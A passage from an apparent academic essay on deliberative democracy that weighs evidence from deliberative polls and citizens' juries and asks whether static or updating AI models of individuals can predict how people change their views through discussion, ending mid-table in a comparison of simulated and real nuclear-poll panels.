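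Elster adds a warning for anyone who values deliberation mainly for its effect on the participants, as Cosmos Institute does when it cites Tocqueville on juries. He thinks Tocqueville could sensibly praise such effects as an observer, but that nobody can make them the main purpose of an institution, because people get them only as by-products of seriously trying to decide something. If he is right, a town that handed its decisions to AI agents but kept holding meetings for its citizens' own good would probably lose that benefit, because the citizens would have nothing to decide.

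### What an exchange can supply

Arguing with an opponent can give a person information, reasons, new options or common ground, and a sense of what the decision means to someone else. If people could get all of these alone, step 2 would be false.

Of the things people gain from disagreeing with others, information is the easiest to get alone. The man with the leaf blower could have learned about the night shifts from a third note. Groups aren't especially good at passing on what their members know, either. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) recounts a 1985 finding by Stasser and Titus that people who met to evaluate candidates often failed to share information that deliberative theorists would expect them to share. Still, whoever writes a note or a briefing paper has to guess what the reader needs to know. In a conversation,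 that person can ask, and the answer may prompt a question that neither side had thought of.

A person can read the opposing case or think of objections alone, but people are usually better at finding faults in someone else's argument than in their own, and an opponent in the room can challenge the particular reason that person relies on. Some arguments change how much a consideration matters to people without telling them any new facts. *Understanding Deliberative Citizens* describes a public forum on the future of the ageing Fremantle Bridge, where participants became less concerned with the bridge's heritage value and more concerned with safety, and their preferred options changed to match.

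Reasons have less effect on some preferences than on others. In *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, Landwehr argues that deliberative theorists tend to reduce preferences to beliefs and so overlook stable interests. A homeowner might accept every argument for a new block of flats and still oppose it because she would lose her view of the sea.

It is much harder to work out alone what a decision means to someone else. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997) that people who try to put themselves in another's place often project their own fears onto that person. In her example, Oregon officials surveyed residents while deciding which medical treatments the state should pay for, and many able-bodied people said they would rather be dead than use a wheelchair. Wheelchair users generally take a far better view of their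 lives. The able-bodied respondents had badly misjudged what that life is like, and thinking harder would probably not have corrected them. Reading what wheelchair users had written might have corrected them without any conversation.

Common ground is partly a fact about a group, and a small example shows why it matters. A town is deciding whether to keep a plot of land as a meadow, build a few houses on it or build many. Three residents rank the options from best to worst:

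- Ana: meadow, few houses, many houses
- Ben: few houses, many houses, meadow
- Carl: many houses, meadow, few houses

Two of the three prefer the meadow to a few houses, two prefer a few houses to many, and two prefer many houses to the meadow. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though no individual's do, so whatever the town picks, a majority would prefer something else.

Ana's and Ben's rankings fit on a single scale from least to most building. Each has a favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. Carl's ranking doesn't fit because he puts the middle option last. Suppose Ben tells him that even a few houses would let some local families stay in the town, and Carl moves the meadow to the bottom of his list. A few houses now beats the meadow by two to one (Ben and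 Carl) and beats many houses by two to one (Ana and Ben). The three still disagree about what would be best, but the vote now has a stable winner.

Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean looked for this effect in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). For each group, they calculated the largest share of people whose rankings fit one common scale. In the example, that share rises from two-thirds to all. It also rose in the real discussions they studied, although people did not generally agree more about what to do. The rise was greater on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. A briefing paper that presented the meadow as a question of how much to build might have had some of the same effect on Carl.

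An opponent seems hardest to replace as a source of new options. The nurse can't draft a compromise around her neighbour's reasons for starting at seven until she knows them, and he may think of a solution that wouldn't have occurred to her. Most research on deliberation doesn't cover this. Researchers usually measure change by asking the same questions before and after, so a participant who has thought of a better plan has nowhere to record it.

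### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them talk in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe the first in *Considered Opinions*. It gathered 301 people in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss rising crime. Similar events have followed in many countries. At America in One Room in 2019, several hundred American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. The organisers reported that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, while a comparison group that stayed at home changed much less.

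A poll in Denmark in 2000 asked whether the country should adopt the euro. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition rose from 37% to 43%. Both sides grew because the share who took neither fell from 18% to 1%. Among those who took a side, support rose only from 55% to 57%. At least 20% of the participants changed their minds more than once, so some may have switched sides and then switched back.

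A poll in South Korea shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In 2017 the government asked a panel of citizens whether it should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, who compared the panel with AI agents, give the share for resuming construction among members who took a side as 57.0% before the panel received any information, 59.3% after presentations and study materials and 59.2% after a three-day session. On these figures it looks as if a month of work changed almost nothing. The committee that ran the poll also counted those who hadn't decided:

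| Stage | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Resume, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| After study materials | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| After the three-day session | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |

The share of undecided members fell by more than 32 percentage points, so about a third of the panel or more took a position. Most of that change came during the three-day session, which included expert presentations, questions to the experts and discussion. The figures can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of hearing from experts. The committee released no individual records for the later stages either, and members who switched sides in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals.

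The Korean figures both support and weaken the predictive claim, because a static model might forecast the panel well and still get many of its members wrong. Someone who ignored the undecided members and assumed that the final split would match the first one would have been only about two points off. But if nobody who began with a position changed it, the newly decided members split about 64% to 36% for resuming construction, and a forecaster who guessed "resume" for all of them would have been wrong about more than a third.

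None of these polls shows that disagreement changed people's views. O'Malley and colleagues complain that organisers treat deliberation as a single treatment, though participants receive briefings, meet experts, talk to strangers and spend a weekend thinking about a subject they normally ignore. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) describes an American experiment that came closer to isolating the effect of other people. Esterling and his co-authors assigned 2,793 people at random to small tables at 19 town hall meetings, which let them estimate how much people's companions affected them. They found that arguments at the table influenced opinions and that people did not simply follow the table's ideology. Opinions were most likely to change where participants thought the discussion was well informed. This is good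 evidence that other people make a difference, though some of that difference could come from facts the companions knew rather than from disagreement.

### Changes before the discussion starts

The best-known evidence against step 2 comes from *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003), a study of a twelve-person citizens' jury in Far North Queensland. In January 2000 the jury spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through World Heritage-listed rainforest. Goodin and Niemeyer surveyed the jurors at the start, after they heard the evidence, and after they discussed it. The jurors' attitudes changed considerably, but far more while they were receiving the evidence than during the formal discussion, and the jurors had the same impression.

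The evidence phase came first and lasted three times as long. According to Thompson and colleagues, Goodin and Niemeyer reject this as the explanation for the result because the changes were neither steady nor in proportion to the time spent. They think the jurors were already deliberating in their own heads. Without anyone arguing with her, a juror who cares most about the reef might at first want the road stabilised to reduce the soil that washes into the sea, then want it closed after hearing that run-off is not the main danger.

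Thompson and colleagues repeated the exercise with three juries and 47 people in Scotland, who considered what principles should govern the building of onshore wind farms. They chose one town with a large wind farm nearby, one where a developer was planning one and one with neither. The jurors heard witnesses on a Saturday, went home for two or three weeks and came back for a day of discussion. They answered the same questions four times. This is how their average opinion of wind power moved on a scale from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive):

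| Town | Start | After the witnesses | After the break | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (no wind farm) | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (planned) | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy (existing) | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| All jurors | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |

About four-fifths of the overall fall came on the day of the witnesses, which supports Goodin and Niemeyer. But the three juries reacted very differently to nearly the same programme, in which only Coldstream had a change of two witnesses. Helensburgh fell by seven points in one day, while Aberfeldy fell by about one, so something besides the information must have affected the jurors. Thompson and colleagues expected Helensburgh to end up the most negative because people there had had no say in the change they faced. A forecaster who knew about the planned wind farm might have expected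 the same. But Helensburgh had 14 jurors, so a few forceful people could also account for much of the drop.

The phase that both studies call "information" also contained much disagreement. In Scotland, two of the three evidence sessions set a witness in favour against a witness opposed. The jurors chose their questions in groups, then put them to the witnesses in front of everyone. This is close to Manin's Athenian assembly, where citizens listen to opposing speakers and make up their own minds. The surveys also couldn't capture the main product of the discussion day, a set of principles that the jurors drafted and ranked together.

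A better test compares people who only receive the information with people who also meet to discuss it. O'Malley and colleagues ran one in Ireland in 2011. They invited 160 people from a national telephone survey to a weekend of discussion on political reform and taxes, and 100 came. A second group received the same information but did not meet, and a third group received nothing. The views of people who only received the information changed very little, while the views of those who also deliberated changed much more. Discussion may not explain the whole difference, because the people who gave up a weekend were more interested in politics than the rest of the population, and they also heard the experts in person and could ask them questions.

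The Irish and Australian results may differ because the jurors in Queensland knew from the start that they would have to discuss the road with one another. Goodin and Niemeyer think the jurors listened differently because they expected to have to defend a position. The Irish people who stayed at home had no such reason to work through the material. If this is right, much of the effect of other people comes before they speak, from the expectation of having to answer them. Nobody has shown this directly. It would matter a great deal for simulating people in deliberation, because someone who sends an agent to talk for them no longer has to prepare for an argument.

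Robert Goodin had already defended solitary deliberation in *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000). He argued that millions of citizens can't all talk to one another, and that even people in conversation spend much of their effort imagining what the other person means. He concluded that people can do a great deal of deliberating alone by imagining absent people, and that good novels and films can help them imagine lives unlike their own. Young's example from Oregon suggests that imagination works best for people whose situation we already partly know, and may fail for those whose views would surprise us most.

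Even if Goodin is right, his case doesn't support replacing a person with a static model. In "deliberation within", a citizen imagines her opponents, but she still does the thinking herself and her view changes. This could support letting the nurse practise on a simulated neighbour before she talks to the real one, but it gives no reason to think that a simulated nurse would reach the view the real nurse would have reached.

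### When discussion makes views more extreme

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that when like-minded people discuss a question, they usually end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. He thought this happens partly because most members know arguments for the side the group started on, so most of the arguments they hear favour that side. People also want the others to think well of them, so they shift once they learn where the group stands. In an experiment, Sunstein and two colleagues had residents of two Colorado towns, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions with people from their own town. The Boulder groups moved to the left and most of the Colorado Springs groups to the right, even in answers that people gave anonymously.

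Elster had raised a similar worry that people who have talked each other into an error all make the same one, whereas the random errors of private voters may partly cancel out. He also wrote that he would have more confidence in a democratic decision if a minority had voted against it than if it had been unanimous, since unanimity may show only that people followed the crowd.

Designed deliberation seems to avoid some of this. Organisers mix people with different opinions, provide balanced material and train moderators to stop anyone from dominating. Among the studies Thompson and colleagues review, Strandberg and Berg found that facilitated discussion prevented opinions from polarising. Himmelroos and Christensen found that deliberation moved people away from the extremes, though they acknowledge that the information may have been responsible. However, Herne and her colleagues found that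 greater knowledge can itself push individuals further apart.

But these protections rarely exist outside such events. *Deliberative Distortions?* points out that everyday political talk is so different from organised deliberation that studies of one reveal little about the other. Evidence from a moderated weekend in Manchester, for example, doesn't show whether two neighbours who have already exchanged angry notes would learn something about each other by talking or become more stubborn.

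Polarization does not undermine step 2 as a claim about prediction. If an hour with like-minded friends strengthens a man's opposition to wind farms, a model built before that hour will understate it, whether or not his new view is wiser. But the direction of the change is fairly easy to guess. A forecaster who knows that a group's members mostly agree at the start, and on what, can expect the group to move further the same way. Polarization is a bigger problem for the claim that the encounter is valuable. Lazar and Manuali hope that meeting opponents will lead people to better-considered preferences, but where talk mostly reinforces prejudice, people who send an agent instead may be no worse off in that respect.

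### How much of step 2 survives

Step 2 holds in a weaker form than Habermas would want. Hearing an opposing case, and learning how a decision affects other people, often changes a person's view or helps them form one they lacked. There is some evidence that live discussion adds something further, but less of it, and it comes mainly from the Irish comparison and the American town halls.

Steps 3 and 4 need only the weaker form, because a static model's record ends before the person hears the witnesses or gets a reply from anyone. The difference matters more for an updating model. A developer could give the model witness statements and briefing papers, which are fixed texts, and ask how the person would react, but supplying a conversation in advance would be much harder. So the more people's views depend on prepared information, the better the prospects for an updating model that reads the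 same material.

The case for step 2 is strongest where many people start out undecided, as in Denmark and Korea, or where the subject has had little public attention, as List and his colleagues found. It is also strong where the people affected know things about their own lives that others would not guess. Elster remarks that much of his discussion fits small-scale politics, such as decisions within a firm or a local community, better than national politics, and quarrels between neighbours seem to be similar. The case is weaker for long-running national disputes in which most people have already heard the main arguments, although America in One Room suggests that some views remain open even there.

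Knowing which questions are open isn't enough to predict which people will change their minds. Thompson and colleagues report that Sanders, who studied deliberative polls, found no effect of knowledge gains on changes of opinion and no other robust predictor of who would change their mind.

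## What a static model of a person can and cannot predict

A static model uses only data from before a discussion, so its accuracy afterwards depends on how well it captured people's views at the start and how many people still hold those views. Nearly all published tests measure only accuracy at the start.

### How developers build one

The simplest method is to put a record of the person into a language model's prompt, the text it reads before it answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built models of 1,052 American adults this way. An AI voice interviewer spoke to each of them for about two hours about their life and views on society, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's transcript, instructed it to imitate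 the person and asked it up to four survey questions at a time. In other versions, they gave the model the person's survey answers instead of the transcript, both together, or only demographic facts such as age, race and party.

Another common method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on some participants' interviews and answers, then tested it on people whose answers it had not been trained on.

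A model can find some answers in the transcript and infer others from it. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues estimated that, for 200 participants, the interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably relies on what it learned from other people's writing. When the researchers removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

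A static model is a function with two inputs:

predicted answer = f(q, D)

Here q is the question, D is the data that someone gathered about the person before the exchange, and f is the language model with everything it learned in training. The answer the person would really give after the exchange depends on more:

later answer = g(q, P, E)

P is the person at the start, including whatever they never told an interviewer, and E is what happens in the exchange. D records only part of P, and f has no input for E. In the leaf-blower dispute, D could include the nurse's two angry notes and a long interview about her life, but not her neighbour's offer to wait until the afternoon. A static model of her gives the same answer before and after they talk, apart from random variation.

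Adding a description of the conversation to the question doesn't solve this, because the user would first have to guess what both neighbours will say. An updating model would receive E as the neighbours talk.

### Accuracy at a single moment

Park and colleagues tested their models on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later and matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The 2024 version of this work became known for a score of 85%. As Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, that figure is the models' accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves, so it doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were right. The revised paper uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for everything except the fine-tuning. Dividing its results by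 79.5% gives these scores:

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% |

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, since a model can hardly be expected to predict answers that people don't repeat, but it gives weak methods high scores. Giving everyone the most common answer ignores the individual and still scores 75%. Measuring progress from that baseline is more informative. The gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency is about 20 percentage points. The interview closes half of it, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds.

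A model can match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose someone without a firm view says yes to a question nine times in ten. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

The retest has a more serious limit when applied to deliberation. Participants answered identically worded questions both times, and nobody in the study argued with them in between. If the wording helped construct their answers, it probably influenced them in the same way each time, so the answers would look stable even if another procedure would have changed them.

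Three of the researchers, including Park, later co-founded Simile, the start-up that sells digital clones. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company.

Peng and colleagues tested how much of a model's accuracy comes from knowing the individual. They made digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article, and put the same questions to the twins. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

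Twins with the full record scored 0.748, twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of personal answers in the full record made almost no difference to this score. They helped more in telling people apart, since the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20 with the full record and about 0.15 with demographic facts alone, though 0.20 is still weak.

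Giving twins a person's full record can improve the correlation between their answers and people's answers without making the twins more accurate. Suppose two people of the same age, sex and background rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on their demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. The fuller twins put the two people in the right order, but all four twins are wrong by one point. A researcher who wants to know which person feels less in control would prefer the fuller twins, but neither person would have reason to let their twin answer for them.

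Most of these results came from GPT-4.1, now an old model, but the newer models Peng and colleagues tried did not do much better. Park and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. Their models with interviews and survey answers matched the real person 73% of the time and matched a model without personal information 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the model without personal information than to the person. Better models or richer records may therefore capture more of the individual. But the studies also used different questions. Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions were new. Deliberation tends to concern specific and unfamiliar questions, so Peng and colleagues' test is probably the better guide to it.

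The predictions in the Brazilian experiment from Gudiño-Rosero's thesis on augmented democracy depended even less on the individual. The volunteers in the test had contributed nothing to the training, and the models received only facts such as their age, sex, education, location and political leaning, so two volunteers who matched on all of these would get identical predictions. The best model still predicted 76.7% of choices between two policies, where guessing would get 50%. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one from outside his programme, all six models were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule that such voters always back Lula. The models also predicted 65–77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where that rule doesn't apply.

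Reversing the order of the two policies also changed some of the models' answers. In some cases they gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time. Order affects people too, but there is no reason to expect it to affect a model and the person it represents in the same way.

None of these tests involved deliberation. Park and colleagues came closest with economic games, in which participants played for real money and decided how far to trust another person or share with them. No model built from prompts clearly predicted their choices better than a guess that everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money and reputation are at stake. For example, an interview might record that the nurse believes in sharing costs fairly without revealing whether she would pay for half a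 leaf blower.

### A test with an exchange

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to deliberation. It used data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might accept, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write one person's criticism from the question, that person's opinion and the draft. They compared these criticisms with the person's own and with those written by models without this training.

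In this study, a model represents a person well if the final statement is worth as much to the participants, on average, as the one they would have reached themselves, even if the model doesn't write what the person would have written. The fine-tuned models did well by this standard. Replacing one person's criticism, or everyone's, with criticism from these models caused little or no loss in estimated approval of the final statement, whereas models without the training did noticeably worse. However, the approval figures came from another AI model, not from the participants.

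It is also unclear how demanding the exchange was. Participants saw only the mediator's draft, never one another's opinions or criticisms. In one example from Jarrett and colleagues, the real participant supported a wealth tax but warned, "as I said earlier", that a severe one would drive wealthy people away. The larger fine-tuned model made much the same point. A model can predict a criticism like this from the person's earlier opinion because the criticism repeats it.

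In some comparisons, replacing one person's criticism with a model's had little effect on the statement, even when the model was poor. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual criticisms. If so, a poor model could go unnoticed, particularly if it left out an objection that only the person it simulates would have made. The researchers intend their models for testing decision procedures, not for replacing people who are accountable for a decision.

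### What happens to accuracy when people switch

A short calculation shows how much an exchange could matter. Take a yes/no question, and let a be the probability that the model gives a person's answer correctly before the exchange. Let s be the share of people who switch during it, and assume for now that they switch independently of the model's errors. Afterwards, the model is right about people it had right who stayed put, and about people it had wrong who switched:

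later accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s

If the model starts at 90% and 30% of people switch, this gives:

(0.9 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66

The accuracy of a perfect model would fall from 100% to 70%. Removing every initial error, perhaps with much longer interviews, would therefore raise later accuracy by only four points. If half of people switch, later accuracy is 50% regardless of the model's initial accuracy.

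The assumption of independence is doubtful, because people with weak views are probably both harder to predict and more likely to switch. In the best case for the model, everyone it was wrong about switches. It is then still right about 70 people out of 100 and becomes right about another 10, for an accuracy of 80%. If nobody it was wrong about switches, accuracy falls to 60%. The extra 10 people in the best case are weak evidence that the model predicts well, since it was wrong about them until they happened to switch to the answer it had given.

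Knowing how many people will switch doesn't necessarily help predict what each person will say. If 30% will switch and a forecaster can't tell who, the best guess for any one person may still be their old answer. Knowing the direction of change can help more. Suppose 100 people are evenly split and 30 of them move from no to yes. A forecaster who expects a shift towards yes and guesses "yes" for everyone will be right about 80 people, while one who repeats everyone's earlier answer will be right about 70.

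Some people would have switched answers even without the exchange. Park and colleagues' participants gave a different answer about one time in five after two weeks without any organised discussion. If 10% of people would have switched anyway, a model that predicted every initial answer correctly would have fallen to 90% accuracy without the exchange, and only the further fall to 70% would be due to the exchange.

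### Right about the total, wrong about the person

Now suppose that 100 people vote on whether their town should sell a plot of land. They start at 60 for and 40 against, and after a discussion 12 people cross in each direction:

| | For afterwards | Against afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| For before | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Against before | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total afterwards | 60 | 40 | 100 |

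A perfect set of static models would give a 60 to 40 split before the discussion, which would still be correct afterwards. But the models would be wrong about the 24 people who switched sides. The error rate would be higher for the original minority (12 of 40, or 30%) than for the original majority (12 of 60, or 20%).

A pollster could be satisfied with this, because the client wants the total. If the town counted the models' votes, it would reach the same decision. But only one model represents the nurse negotiating over a leaf blower, and if it were wrong about her, an opposite mistake about someone else wouldn't correct her agreement. Small groups have a similar problem. A committee of five drawn from the 100 might include two people who had switched from support to opposition and nobody who had switched the other way.

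A pollster may not need models of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that estimates the distribution of opinions without using interviews or individual records. On new questions from surveys of a kind already in its training data, about 4.5% of people would have to change their answer for its estimate to match the real distribution. The figure is 5.6% when the national result is used as the estimate. Gudiño-Rosero also got much better results for the group than for individuals. The real choices of 5% of his volunteers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group. When he added simulated choices for some of the others, the figure rose to about 75%.

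But errors cancel only if they point in different directions, and often they don't. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), digital twins of Americans missed the real results by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, partly because the twins agreed with one another too much. In Pew's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that on a typical question, the average of all their twins' answers was only about as close to the truth as the average of ten real people's answers would be.

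In *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), Pew Research Center also reports that the twins' estimate of President Trump's approval stayed at 46% from January to April 2026, while real approval fell from 37% to 34%. Real approval had last been that high in early 2025, which suggests that the twins reflected older opinion. But their estimate was already nine points too high in January, so the later fall explains only three of the twelve points of error in April. Given errors of this size, an election forecast that came close to the result, like the one in Oklahoma, is weak evidence of how such tools will do on the next question.

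### When the earlier view is the better guide

A static model can still be useful if few people switch. If it starts out 90% accurate and 5% of people switch, its later accuracy is 86%. Switching could be rare for people like the parent who objects to diesel trucks, or in a national dispute where most people have already heard the arguments. Revising a model's answers can also make them less accurate. This may have happened in an experiment in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), where real people changed their ratings less than most of their simulated counterparts did after seeing other people's ratings.

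Some changes of view are also short-lived. Suppose 30 people out of 100 switch during a heated meeting and 20 of them switch back within a week. A perfect record from before the meeting would match 90 people's views at the end of that week, while one from just after it would match only 80. The older record is more accurate whenever more than half of those who switched return to their earlier view. The students who chose between imaginary jobs showed a similar pattern, with many of their ratings drifting back within 15 minutes.

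The earlier view may also deserve more weight if the exchange was manipulative. Suppose a salesman tells an elderly man that his roof will collapse by winter, and the man signs a contract that afternoon. A model built the week before would have wrongly predicted that he wouldn't sign, but his family would probably trust it over the signature as a guide to what he wants. Many countries let people cancel contracts they signed on the doorstep for a similar reason. Political discussion can distort people's views too. Lavi, who proposes an AI delegate for every citizen, accepts that the public can be misled, follow the herd and drift towards extreme views.

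But a static model can't distinguish a manipulative exchange from a good one, because it doesn't take the exchange as input. Even if the roof were about to collapse, the model would still have predicted that the man didn't want a new one. Someone has to look at what the salesman said and check the roof before deciding which of the man's two views to trust.

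## Whether simulated people change their minds as real people do

A defender of simulated people can accept all of this about static models and reply that developers should build models that update instead. Most language models playing the nurse will revise their stance when given her neighbour's offer to wait until the afternoon, and the result usually reads like a person reconsidering. It is harder to tell whether the nurse herself would have changed her mind in the same way.

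To predict the nurse's response other than by luck, the model has to start from the view she actually holds. The simulated nurse then has to change her view because of what her neighbour says, so that a rude reply has a different effect from a generous one, and change it about as much as the real nurse would, in the same direction. A model that always has her give way after a few rounds, whatever anyone says, would be right if the real nurse gave way, but it would make the same prediction if her neighbour had threatened to start at six.

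### Agents that debate alone

Jang and colleagues checked these requirements with 640 simulated Koreans, each with a profile that gave their age, sex, education, region and a short life story. Six language models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, played these people and answered eight policy questions from two national surveys. Each question offered two positions, such as solving environmental problems mainly through stronger penalties or mainly through voluntary efforts.

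The simulated people's starting views matched the real survey poorly. The share choosing a position differed from the survey's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Where the survey showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, the main model, GPT-6-sol, got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51. Profiles with only four demographic facts did about as well as those with life stories.

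Jang and colleagues then put the agents into rooms of six, three on each side. Every agent read the whole discussion so far and spoke once per round for three rounds. The researchers privately asked each agent for its position before the debate and after every round. Between 35 and 50% of agents changed sides, and on six of the seven questions with balanced rooms, the even split became a clear majority. (On the eighth question, too few agents held one of the positions to form balanced rooms.) When a room goes from an even split to unanimity, half its members have switched, so the rates near 50% mostly come from rooms that became almost unanimous.

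This looks like persuasion, but the researchers also ran a control that they call a sealed monologue. The same agents took the same number of turns on the same question, but each saw only what it had said itself. These are the average numbers of GPT-6-sol agents, out of six, who held the survey's first position at the end:

| Question | After a debate | After a monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth first | 5.70 | 5.70 |
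| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate strategy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Climate technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Education and childcare | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Economic support for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

Across the six models, 41–50% of agents switched in debates and 39–44% in monologues. In five of the models, Jang and colleagues could rule out an average difference of more than half an agent per room. In the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash, the difference may have been slightly larger.

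Random variation doesn't explain this. When the researchers asked GPT-6-sol's agents the same question again without having them speak, 16% of answers changed, but in both directions, and the rooms stayed close to an even split. Producing a few turns of argument was enough to move most agents in the same direction.

The simulated rooms also ended with similar positions, whatever positions they started with. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol rooms that started unanimous for one position ended close to rooms that started unanimous for the other. With another model, GPT-6-luna, rooms of six agents who all wanted a better school curriculum ended with all six preferring more support for childcare. The most likely explanation is that each model has a default answer to each question and its agents move towards it. Taubenfeld and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that simulated partisans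 drifted towards the underlying model's stance.

Real people can also change their minds without hearing from anyone else, as Goodin and Niemeyer argued about the Queensland jurors. But the Irish people who were given the information and stayed at home changed their views very little, while the simulated agents changed theirs about as much alone as in a group.

The averages also hide some real influence. For GPT-6-sol, the final count in a room differed between debate and monologue by 0.32 agents more than it differed between two runs of the monologue. The figure was 1.20 on penalties versus voluntary efforts, the one question that divided GPT-6-sol's agents before they spoke. So other agents seem to matter when the model has no strong default. This isn't encouraging, because models aren't undecided on the same questions as the public. Real Koreans split 53 to 47 on the housing question,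 where GPT-6-sol's agents began at 98 to 2, and 51 to 49 on climate technology, where the agents began at 12 to 88.

### What one line in the prompt can do

In the debates described so far, the agents were not told their own opinions, and their private answers never entered the conversation. An agent that "switched" may therefore have had no record of its earlier position, whereas a person in a meeting usually remembers which side she was on when she arrived.

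Jang and colleagues added a line to the first-round prompt that restated the agent's own survey answer. The share of agents that switched sides fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% for the other models. In a separate run, the agents opened by arguing for a side the researchers had assigned them, and none switched. When the researchers hid the agent's own statements before the final survey, 47% switched, but none did when they hid an ally's statements instead.

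A developer can therefore make the same simulated citizen stubborn or pliable by including or omitting one sentence. With the sentence, agents hardly update their views, and without it they forget them. Neither setting is based on anything known about the citizen, and a developer who wants something in between would need to know how stubborn the real person is.

Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem. When two other language models graded the debates, rooms where no agent had changed sides scored higher for respect than rooms where 47% of agents had, and about the same for the quality of their reasons. The monologues scored at least as well as the debates on both measures. These grades are rough, because even two human graders often disagreed about the same statement, but they give no sign that discussions score higher when agents listen to each other.

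### The nuclear panel, simulated

For a comparison with people who really deliberated, Jang and colleagues turned to the Shin-Kori poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents per model from the records of actual respondents, matched to the panel on opening opinion, sex and age. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and debated in 83 groups of six. The table gives the share for resuming construction among those who took a side:

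| | At the start | After the summaries | After the debate | After a monologue instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |
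| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |

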